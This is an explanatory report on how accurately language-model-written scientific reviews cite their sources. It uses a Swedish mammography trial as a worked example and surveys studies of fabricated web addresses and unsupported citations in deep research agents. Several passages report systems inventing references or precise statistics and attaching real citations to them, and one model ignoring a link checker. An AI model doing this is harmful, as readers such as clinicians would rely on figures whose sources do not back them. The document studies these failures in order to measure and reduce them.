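# Reliability of scientific reviews written by language models: unsourced statistics, missing context and unstated limitations

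## What must a review say before a reader can check its numbers?

An evidence synthesis combines the findings of several studies on a question. Doctors, guideline panels and researchers rely on these syntheses because nobody has time to read every study behind a decision. Language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text, now write them too. Their syntheses are usually fluent, but the recurring complaint is that they omit information readers need to check them: the study a percentage came from, the conditions under which a finding held, and weaknesses in the evidence or in the search.

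Syntheses vary widely in rigour. In a narrative review, the authors choose and arrange the studies as they judge best. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to collect and combine studies that address a clearly formulated question. For example, in *Impact of Cataract Surgery on Postural Control and Fall Risk in Adults*, Pereira, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) searched four databases, gave the date of the last search, had two people screen the records independently, and included twelve studies.

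Some systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, in which the reviewers compute a weighted average of the studies' estimates of an effect. Pereira and colleagues left it out because the studies they reviewed differed too much in outcomes, timing and comparison groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled three studies of AI-assisted reading of breast X-rays. The pooled estimate was 1.13 times as many cancers detected, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.55, but the review advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

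A language model may write a review from memory, producing both the text and the references from what training left in its parameters, with no document open. In a retrieval-based system, a search program first fetches passages and the model writes from those. In a deep research agent, one or more models plan the search, run it, read the results, search again and write a long cited report. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agentic systems of this general kind, which break a goal into subtasks, call tools, inspect intermediate outputs and prepare scientific reports. To check a number, a reader needs its provenance, the record of where it came from: the study, the table or page, the group, the outcome and the time point. A model writing from memory has no such record to include, while a model working from documents could include one but may not.

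### One trial, worked through

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an alternative in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those not detected at screening but found before the next round. The table lists what a reader needs to check this result. The group sizes and the absolute difference come from The ASCO Post's summary of the trial, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

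| Element | In this trial |
|---|---|
| Study | Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026: a randomized non-inferiority trial |
| Population | Women in Sweden's screening programme, median age about 54 |
| Comparator | Double reading by radiologists, without AI |
| Outcome | Breast cancers that screening did not detect |
| Time point | Up to the next round, or two years after the last scheduled one |
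| Denominator | 53,043 women with AI support, 52,872 without |
| Relative effect | Ratio of 0.88, that is, 12% lower |
| Absolute effect | 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women, or 0.21 fewer per 1,000 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio; from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 |
| Pointer | "Findings" paragraph of the abstract; volume 407, pages 505–514 |

Researchers already expect each other to report most of these ten entries for a number. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials, covers the measurement and time point of every outcome. For the results, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* calls for the number of participants in each analysis, the result for each group, the estimated effect with its precision and, for yes-or-no outcomes, both absolute and relative effects. Guidance for reviews covers the pointer. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*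 (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) suggests giving the origin of each data point in a footnote, a table column or a link to the relevant text.

A review should give the absolute effect because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure, as Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The 12% reduction in interval cancers, for example, amounts to about one fewer cancer for every 4,800 women screened, and even that difference may not be real.

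Human authors often fail to report both relative and absolute effects too. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* examined published trial reports and found both, with their confidence intervals, in only 8% of them. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* puts the range across several such surveys at 8% to 20%. So a model that summarizes papers faithfully will often have no absolute effect to copy. *Current practice* also raises a fair objection to requiring both effects: the event rate in each group, plus one effect estimate of either kind, arguably gives the full picture. That seems right for a reader's purposes, because a reader can calculate the ratio and the difference from rates of 1.55 and 1.76 but can't work out either rate from "12% fewer".

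AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* gets the arithmetic right, but "cuts" implies a causal reduction that the trial did not establish. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two ways of reading mammograms led to identical rates, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

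Gommers and colleagues established non-inferiority. They had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could show that it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. This result is useful because the procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading workload, but it does not show that AI-supported reading did better. It would also be wrong to write "AI made no difference to interval cancers", because the data are compatible with a reduction of a third. The headline also omits who read the mammograms, and no arm of the trial tested AI alone. AusDoc explains below the headline that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while those scored 10 went to double reading.

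The trial's other well-known figures are for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8% without (68.9 to 78.3), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). These are percentages of the women with cancer, a few hundred in each group, not of the 53,000 women screened. A reader who has the underlying rates can recalculate them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to 7.95 and 6.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity is then 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%, with AI support and 5.0 out of 6.76, or 74.0%, without, which matches the published 73.8% up to rounding.

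The recalculation also shows that about two thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from screening finding more cancers. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, sensitivity with AI support would still have been 78.4%. Some of those extra cancers might have surfaced only years later, or never. So "AI raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%" is true, but it doesn't show that fewer women had a missed cancer that soon caused problems.

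### Four faults that go by one name

People tend to call any bad number from a language model a hallucination. The word merges faults that need different remedies, and coverage of the Swedish trial happens to supply examples of several. (These come from trade news and medical journals, not from tests of language models.)

A *false* statistic does not match the facts. The table in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* lists 89 and 75 invasive interval cancers "per 1,000 women". Those are the total counts in groups of about 53,000 women, and the same table gives 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000 for interval cancers of every type. The headline is also false, because an interval cancer is by definition one that screening did not find.

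A *fabricated* statistic, quotation or reference has no source. If a model supported the Swedish result by citing a 15% reduction in a replication that nobody ran, a reader who searched for the paper would not find it.

A *misattributed* statistic is real but is assigned to the wrong study, group, outcome or run. This is an easy mistake to make with the MASAI trial, because its investigators have published three separate analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, reports them separately. The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support against 5.1 without, which just missed significance (p = 0.052). The later analysis of all 105,915 women found 6.4 against 5.0 (p = 0.0021). If a model attributed the interim numbers to the full trial, readers would wrongly believe that the trial failed to show better detection.

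A statistic is *unverifiable* if the text doesn't give a reader enough information to trace it to its source. "Research shows 12% fewer interval cancers with AI" is unverifiable, whether or not it is true.

These faults can occur separately. Falsehood concerns the facts, fabrication and misattribution concern the number's origin, and unverifiability concerns what the reader has to check it with. A fabricated number can be right by luck. A model could also copy "89 per 1,000 women" from AuntMinnie and link to the exact table, and the statistic would be sourced and traceable but wrong. Smaller errors are harder to classify. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly marks the 12% as nonsignificant but then reports a "6.7% increase in sensitivity". Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 9%. The phrase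 would not mislead readers if the figures for the two groups appeared beside it.

### Three tests of a citation

A cited work may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on the topic but not support the claim. A reader can check that the work exists by looking up its title, and can usually check its topic by reading the abstract. Checking that it supports the claim takes longer, because the reader has to find the passage and compare it with the claim's exact wording.

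Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote that the MASAI researchers had noted "significant decreases in interval breast cancer rates". Suppose a review repeats this and cites *The Lancet*. The paper exists and is on topic, but its p-value of 0.41 contradicts the claim, at least in the statistical sense that "significant" has in a trial report. For numbers, the most important test of a citation is whether the cited paper supports the specific claim.

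Two measures score how well citations support a review's claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human judges to apply both to search engines that answer in generated prose with references. Here is a toy review of five sentences, all of which need a source.

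| Sentence | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial randomized about 106,000 women. | Gommers and colleagues | Yes |
| Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. | Gommers and colleagues | Yes |
| Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. | Gommers and colleagues | Yes |
| AI support significantly reduced interval cancers. | Gommers and colleagues | No |
| AI support cut reading workload by 44%. | None | – |

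Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The workload claim is true (the full-population analysis found a 44.2% reduction), but it still lowers recall, because recall measures the share of claims a reader can verify, not the share that are correct.

Precision and recall have to be reported together. Deleting the bad citation from the fourth sentence raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60% and the false claim remains in the text. A writer could also cite one easy sentence, leave the other four uncited, and report 100% precision with a recall of 20%.

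Neither score accounts for omissions. If the toy review's fourth sentence were changed to "The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support", the citation would support it. If the workload claim also had its proper reference, the review would score 100% on both measures. Its reader still would not know that the 12% difference might be due to chance unless the review also described the strength of its evidence.

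### How good is the evidence, and how good was the search?

PRISMA 2020 (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a 27-item checklist of what systematic reviews should report. Page and colleagues warn against using it to grade how well reviewers did the work. A review can follow the whole checklist and still be poor, but readers can then see why.

Items 11 and 18 cover *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or analysis push its result away from the truth. Two such flaws are poor concealment of who will get which treatment and heavy loss of participants during follow-up. A common tool for assessing randomized trials is RoB 2, from the review organization Cochrane. It covers five domains: the randomization process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of which result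 to report. Assessors judge each domain as low risk, some concerns or high risk. In the review that Page and colleagues present as a model, two people did this independently for every study, and a study's overall rating was that of its worst domain.

The same guidance rejects sentences like "two of eight studies successfully blinded participants", which machine summaries could easily contain. Readers can't verify this statistic about study quality because they can't tell which two studies it counts. As with any other unverifiable statistic, the solution is a table with a row for each study.

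Missing results can also bias a review. PRISMA items 14 and 21 cover results that researchers never published or left out of their papers. In one PRISMA example, four trials of the dementia drug latrepirdine had measured patients on a clinical rating of change, but the reviewers could extract results from only one, which showed a small, statistically significant benefit. They declined to draw a conclusion. A model that summarized the available paper would report the benefit, cite it correctly and pass every test in the previous section.

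*Certainty of evidence* (items 15 and 22) is a rating of how much confidence a whole body of studies gives in an estimated effect. The usual system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, indirectness (the studies address a somewhat different question) and likely publication bias. They may raise it under some conditions, such as a very large effect. Page and colleagues want reviews to give the rating and the reason for any downgrade wherever the result appears, including in the abstract and conclusions.

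Certainty and risk of bias are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely, as they do in the cataract review. All twelve of its studies scored at least 90% on the checklist that Pereira and colleagues used, well above their threshold for low risk of bias. Pereira and colleagues still describe the certainty of the effect as limited. Most of the evidence was observational, the studies varied widely, and the direction of the results depended on what counted as a fall. Some cohorts that asked patients about their falls found 54% to 78% lower risk after surgery on the first eye, while analyses of hospital records found 27% more admissions for fall injuries in the first year. Pereira and colleagues print the 54% to 78% range without confidence intervals, so even a model's accurate summary of that sentence would lack them. If the summary also dropped "self-reported", it would make the mixed evidence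 look consistently favorable.

PRISMA separates two kinds of limitation statement, and each needs its own sentence or paragraph. Item 23b covers the limits of the evidence, such as few studies, small samples, biased designs, or populations unlike the reader's patients. Item 23c covers the limits of the review itself, such as a search of English-language papers only, or reports the reviewers could not obtain. Page and colleagues give an unusually frank example, in which the reviewers acknowledged that two people screened only 30% of the titles and abstracts and one person screened the rest, and cited research showing that single screening can miss up to 13% of relevant studies.

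A general remark that more research is needed satisfies neither item. Under the guidance, authors should also comment on the potential impact of each limitation of the review process. A language model that has read eleven abstracts and one full paper would have to report that and name the conclusions that the full texts of the other eleven could overturn.

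## How often do the citations in AI-written reports support their claims?

Most citations in AI-written reports lead to a real page on the right topic, but fewer support the claim they are cited for. Published support rates range from 7% to 94%, depending on the system and on what the researchers counted.

### Sources that do not exist

The easiest check is whether a cited web page exists, because software can request its address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses that ten commercial systems cited when answering the same 100 research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy, and as hallucinated if it had no copy from any date, meaning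 that the address had probably never existed.

Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the cited web addresses failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest share with no archived copy and cited about 113 addresses per report, so an average report contained about 15 that had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than ordinary models with a search tool (10.7% against 4.8%), but nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. The only other agent, OpenAI's, had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary models.

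Rao and colleagues infer that a page never existed from its absence from the archive. A real page that the archive missed would therefore count as hallucinated, so the rates could be somewhat too high, although the researchers regard them as lower bounds.

A second test covered 168,021 web addresses that three models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's failure rate in mathematics was 4.0%.

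Dead links seem fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave these three models a link checker and let them revise their answers, confirmed failures fell below 1% for all three. However, the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses because of obstacles such as paywalls and blocked access. The model also has to act on the results, and the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses after the checker had shown that they failed.

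In biomedicine, a citation is often a PubMed or trial-registry number. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on unsolved medical research questions. The models could use ten biomedical search tools. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) matched no record. More than 99% of the numbers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1. Most of GLM-5.1's nonexistent numbers were trial registration numbers.

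*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked the references ChatGPT-5 gave when answering questions from American orthopaedic guidelines. It compared every element of each reference with its PubMed record and found 49.34% of references fully correct. A single typing error could make a reference count as incorrect, so the rest were not necessarily fabricated. Fabricated references do reach published papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

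### Real pages that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC measured, in the same reports, whether cited pages existed, were on topic and supported the claims. They used 130 research questions and 14 models, each of which could search the web and had to write reports with inline citations. A program that didn't use a language model split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Software then fetched the linked pages, and a language model judged, in separate checks, whether each page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A pair failed the support check if the facts were missing from the page or the judgment was uncertain.

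More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. For all 11 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic. A smaller share of the closed models' citations supported their claims, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models scored 24%, 34% and 51%, and on most questions they produced no properly cited report.

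Practically all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the linked pages were on topic, but only 48% of the sentence–link pairs passed the factual check. A reader who only skimmed the linked pages would notice few problems. Newer models were not consistently better in this test. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 (59%), and Claude Opus 4.6 (54%) scored well below Opus 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59%) scored above Sonnet 4.5 (52%).

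Several features of the test probably make support look worse than it was. If a passage ended with a link, the program assigned that link to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a model writes four sentences, takes only the last from a source, and puts the link at the end. The program checks the link against all four sentences, and only one passes, so the score is 25%. The three unsourced sentences are a real fault, but the link is a good citation for the sentence it follows. This rule also makes the ranking of models less reliable, because it penalizes models that cite once per paragraph more than models that cite every sentence.

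The judge also compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combined figures from two papers and correctly cited both could fail both checks.

It is unclear whether truncation affected the factual score. The topic check used only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, which in a scientific paper might cover the abstract and part of the introduction. Onweller and colleagues do not mention this limit for the factual check, and their pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both checks without showing a cut for either. If the limit applied to both, a correct number from a results table far down the page would have counted as unsupported.

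Each model may have answered only 30 questions (or a multiple of 30) rather than 130, because the published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 reports but not with 130. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual judgments by hand but report no rate of agreement, and the choice of judge can change such scores considerably.

Finally, some of the questions came from a benchmark spanning 22 fields and others from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. Neither set asks for a systematic review, so the 39–77% range can't be applied directly to scientific reviews. The range does show that a working, relevant link is weak evidence that a number is right.

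### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, mainly searches and page visits, for two models. The table gives the share of sentence–link pairs that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
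| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. At every level, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more retrieved text to handle mixes up which fact came from which page.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. More searching probably also produces longer reports. If those reports have more uncited sentences before each link, the backward-crediting rule alone would lower the score. Deeper searches may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

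The size of the fall is uncertain too, because Onweller and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for this experiment. At 50 calls, Claude scored 98.0% on topic and 61.2% on support. The smallest sample that fits both figures is 49 citations, with 48 passing on topic and 30 on support. If each level had about 50 citations, Claude's 22-point decline would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

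GPT-5.4's decline is much larger, but oddly uneven. The model lost 33 points as the limit rose from 2 to 10 calls, only 9 more between 10 and 100, and then 20 between 100 and 150. In the main comparison, where the closed models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48%, which is higher than its score in this experiment at any limit of 10 or more. Either the two tests differ in something besides the number of calls, or the scores are very noisy.

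The data give no evidence that more searching improves citations, and some evidence that it harms them. Link tests by Rao and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-5.1 cited 46 links per question and 8.5% failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11 and 4.2% failed.

### Biomedical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide an earlier baseline for medicine in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They tested seven models with SourceCheckup, a program that checks the statements in a model's answer against the sources cited for them, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and sources sometimes contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly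 half its answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported the program's results.

The same text will look worse when scored by answer than by statement, which matters when comparing studies. If the 30% of statements that were unsupported had been scattered at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7^5). Half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so either they were very short or the unsupported statements clustered in certain answers.

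Jeong's 2026 audit also measured how often the cited papers that existed supported the claims. A language model rated the support as full, partial or absent based on each paper's title and abstract. Of 4,649 citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. In one case, a model reported vaccine efficacy of about 91% and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. This was a misattribution rather than a fabrication, because the figure was roughly correct.

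A judge that reads only abstracts can miss numbers that appear only in the full text. Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations using full texts and found 16.1% unsupported. Using abstracts therefore does not seem to have inflated the rate, though the small sample leaves an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way. The choice of judge made more difference, as the unsupported share fell to 10.6% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge.

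Jeong also had a person without medical expertise read 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed on. The person rejected 6, Opus 11 and the original judge 18. The models may have been too strict, or the person may have wrongly accepted some citations because the papers were on the right topic. Jeong leaves this open until medical experts have checked the sample.

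The share of unsupported citations also varied widely between models. The original judge found no support for 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of GLM-5.1's, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the total, so counting the three models equally would nearly double the overall unsupported rate, to 30%. The audit did not cover citations from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro, which answered some of the same questions.

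Among 879 answers, those with at least one citation that did not support its claim were about as likely as the rest to meet the requirement of citing real evidence for key claims. Many answers contained both supporting and unsupporting citations, so a reader who finds that one reference is sound learns little about the others.

Jeong had a language model write the reference answers, and their citations were even less reliable. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but about 74% of the citations did not support the claim. Jeong therefore did not treat those citations as correct when grading the other models, and any benchmark with model-written answers probably needs the same precaution.

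In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined an AI-written scoping review (one that maps the research on a question) about how training one limb strengthens the other. The review listed 62 citations, but it counted some works twice because they appeared at two web addresses. Two other citations led to general topic pages on Science.gov, so the specialists could not tell which articles the model was citing. They also found wrong citations and uncited sentences, and judged the referencing too inaccurate to trust.

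### Why the percentages differ so much

Rao and colleagues quote a citation accuracy of 78–94% from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 22 fields. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so subject matter can't account for much of the gap between 78–94% and 39–77%.

The gap is smaller in the full results. Du and colleagues tested 16 products in April and May 2025, and the full range was 39–94%. Three products from Perplexity fell below the quoted range, at 39%, 49% and 74%.

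The counting rules also differ. Du and colleagues had a language model list only the statements in each report that came with a web address, merging repeats of the same fact. This method would probably find one cited statement in the four-sentence passage described earlier and score the passage 100%, while the method of Onweller and colleagues would score it 25%.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both citation precision and citation recall for AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia. On 50 questions from the same benchmark, precision was 87.6% and recall was 64.5%. Most of AI-Q's citations supported their claims, but more than a third of the claims that needed support did not have it, a problem that a developer could leave out by reporting only precision.

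On a smaller set of 20 questions, Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the benchmark's leaderboard in May 2026. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original sources. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented.

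| Source | Systems | What the researchers counted | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 16 products, spring 2025 | Statements with a link | 39–94% |
| Wu and colleagues | Seven models | Whole answers | 10–50% fully |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with search | Individual statements | About 70% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 closed models | Sentences paired with each link, including links credited backwards | 39–77% |
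| Jeong | Three open-weight models | Biomedical citations that exist | 37% fully, 84% at least partly |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source agents | All sentences that need a citation | 7–59% |

Studies also differ in how much support they require from a source. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical guideline text, instructs its judge to pass a claim that the source states or clearly implies, and to accept an abstract as evidence if it explicitly reports the finding. In Jeong's results, counting partial support as a pass raises the pass rate for the same citations from 37% to 84%.

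The two studies also tested different systems. Du and colleagues tested finished products, while Onweller and colleagues placed newer models in their own search agent and required a minimum amount of searching. Neither team scored the other's reports, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the systems and how much from the scoring.

The rates per citation help a reader decide whether to trust a particular link. Even the better systems fail often enough that important statistics need checking. Recall is more useful for judging whether a whole review is verifiable, because it also counts the claims that have no source.

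### Medical answer services

*OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) describes a search tool that gives clinicians a written answer to a question or patient case. The company behind the tool says its answers are based on the latest research and always come with sources.

The company's claim about references has some support. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* compared texts on eye medicine from six tools with texts by experts. OpenEvidence was the only tool whose citations were all accurate and complete, while the other five produced many fictitious or incomplete ones. It still scored below the experts in every category except literature support. Accurate references give it an advantage over the general chatbots, but they do not show that each paper supports the sentence citing it.

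In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence questions about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but the score for argument and evidence was lower, at 75%. The raters were the study's authors, and they judged the answers as a whole rather than checking each citation against its source.

Even a citation that supports its claim may be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, given its design, age, study population and institutional authority. The six-country test suggests why this matters, since the clinicians found that answers matched management guidelines better when searches were made from the United States than from elsewhere.

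## How does a statistic lose its source, and can a system keep the two together?

A number in a journal article appears with its table header, group, denominator and confidence interval. Before it reaches an AI-written report, it may pass through a search index, a page summary, a set of notes and a draft, and any of these steps can separate it from the details needed to check it. One example is the figure of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, from the Swedish mammography trial. Its path through these steps is hypothetical here, but researchers have measured what goes wrong at several of them.

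### Memory and fragments

A model that writes from memory may produce "1.55 per 1,000", but it has no record of the documents behind the figure, so if a user asks for a reference, it has to generate one the way it generates any other text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fabricated 78–90% of its research citations in tests described in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026). When such models did cite real papers, the abstracts mostly did not support the claims, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026).

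A search tool gives the model real text to work from, but usually in pieces. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free system that answers scientific questions from an index of 285.6 million passages, cut from 11.7 million papers. Each passage has at most 480 tokens (roughly 350 words) and shares up to one sentence with its neighbours. The software tries to cut at the ends of sentences and sections, but a long results table has no sentences. A passage that began halfway down a table could contain 1.55 and 1.76 without the group names or the words "per 1,000 women". A model would then have to guess the unit or take it from another passage.

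Developers can avoid some of this damage. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for about 114,000 papers on language technology that never splits a table and puts the section and subsection titles at the start of every passage. But a converter first turns each PDF into plain text and replaces figures and some formulas with placeholders, so a number that appears only in a chart is lost before anyone searches for it.

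### Notes made from notes

In a deep research agent, the model that writes the report may never receive the retrieved passages. A *searcher* condenses web pages, a *researcher* writes notes from the searcher's output, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report from the notes. To find which step lost the support, Hirsch and colleagues, whose low recall scores for three open-source agents appeared in the previous section, compared each step's output with its input rather than with the original web pages.

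Their test checks one sentence at a time. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If those passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination and the test stops. Otherwise, the judge sets aside the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. Finally, it compares the sentence's citations with those of the passages that sentence depends on. The table gives the four possible errors, with examples that Hirsch and colleagues found in AI-Q.

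| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input does not fully support | Invented commands for a cloud service and cited the service's real manual |
| Uncited input reliance | Used input that had no citation | Explained how to interpret a trading model, using an uncited passage from the notes |
| Uncited output | Used cited input but gave no citation | Paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link |
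| Insufficient citations | Gave a citation that does not cover the input it used | Gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for parts of central banks' reserves, but linked a different World Bank document from the one in the notes |

"Hallucination" here means content that the agent's input doesn't support. The test treats that input as true, so it doesn't catch false numbers copied from it, and it counts a true number added from memory as a hallucination.

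Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 questions from a general research benchmark. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, which gave 110 to 200 outputs for each step. For extracts copied word for word, they asked only whether the source page supported the whole extract, because a quotation can mislead if it leaves out the sentence before it.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
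|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Errors were least common when an agent worked on one page at a time. Merging several pages is harder because the agent has to track which page each fact came from. In the mammography example, a note might combine interval cancer rates from one paper with detection rates from another and cite only one of the papers.

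The gap between 0.9% and 62% does not measure the effect of merging alone, because GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's one-page summaries, while AI-Q's multi-page summaries came from Tavily, a commercial search service. The choice of model matters, since TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries, written by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had errors about 16 times as often as MS-Agent's.

In one of the AI-Q reports, a statistic was given the wrong source. A researcher wrote in a note that infrastructure made up 6–7% of the assets of large pension-related investors and about 9% of the portfolios of public pension reserve funds. The researcher attributed both figures to a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and linked the survey. The figures appeared in other documents in the researcher's input, but the OECD survey did not support them. The orchestrator then copied the figures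 and the link into the final report. Its sentence matched the note exactly, so checking only that last step would have missed the error.

A later rewrite can also make an error harder to notice. The researcher that made up the cloud-service commands had listed specific options, which an engineer could have checked against the manual. The orchestrator condensed them into a general remark that the service supports scheduled limits, and kept the citation.

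### Where the errors in the final report began

Hirsch and colleagues next traced the unsupported sentences in each final report backwards, testing the orchestrator first. If its sentence passed, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and repeated the test there.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors, the researchers for 14.8% and the searchers for 0.4%. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% and the agent that drafts chapters accounted for the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator accounted for all of the errors.

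AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the final errors, even though its researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a number and gives it a citation, and the orchestrator repeats the number without the citation, the trace records a missing citation at the orchestrator and never reaches the invention. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the last step did something wrong, and it probably overstates how many problems began there.

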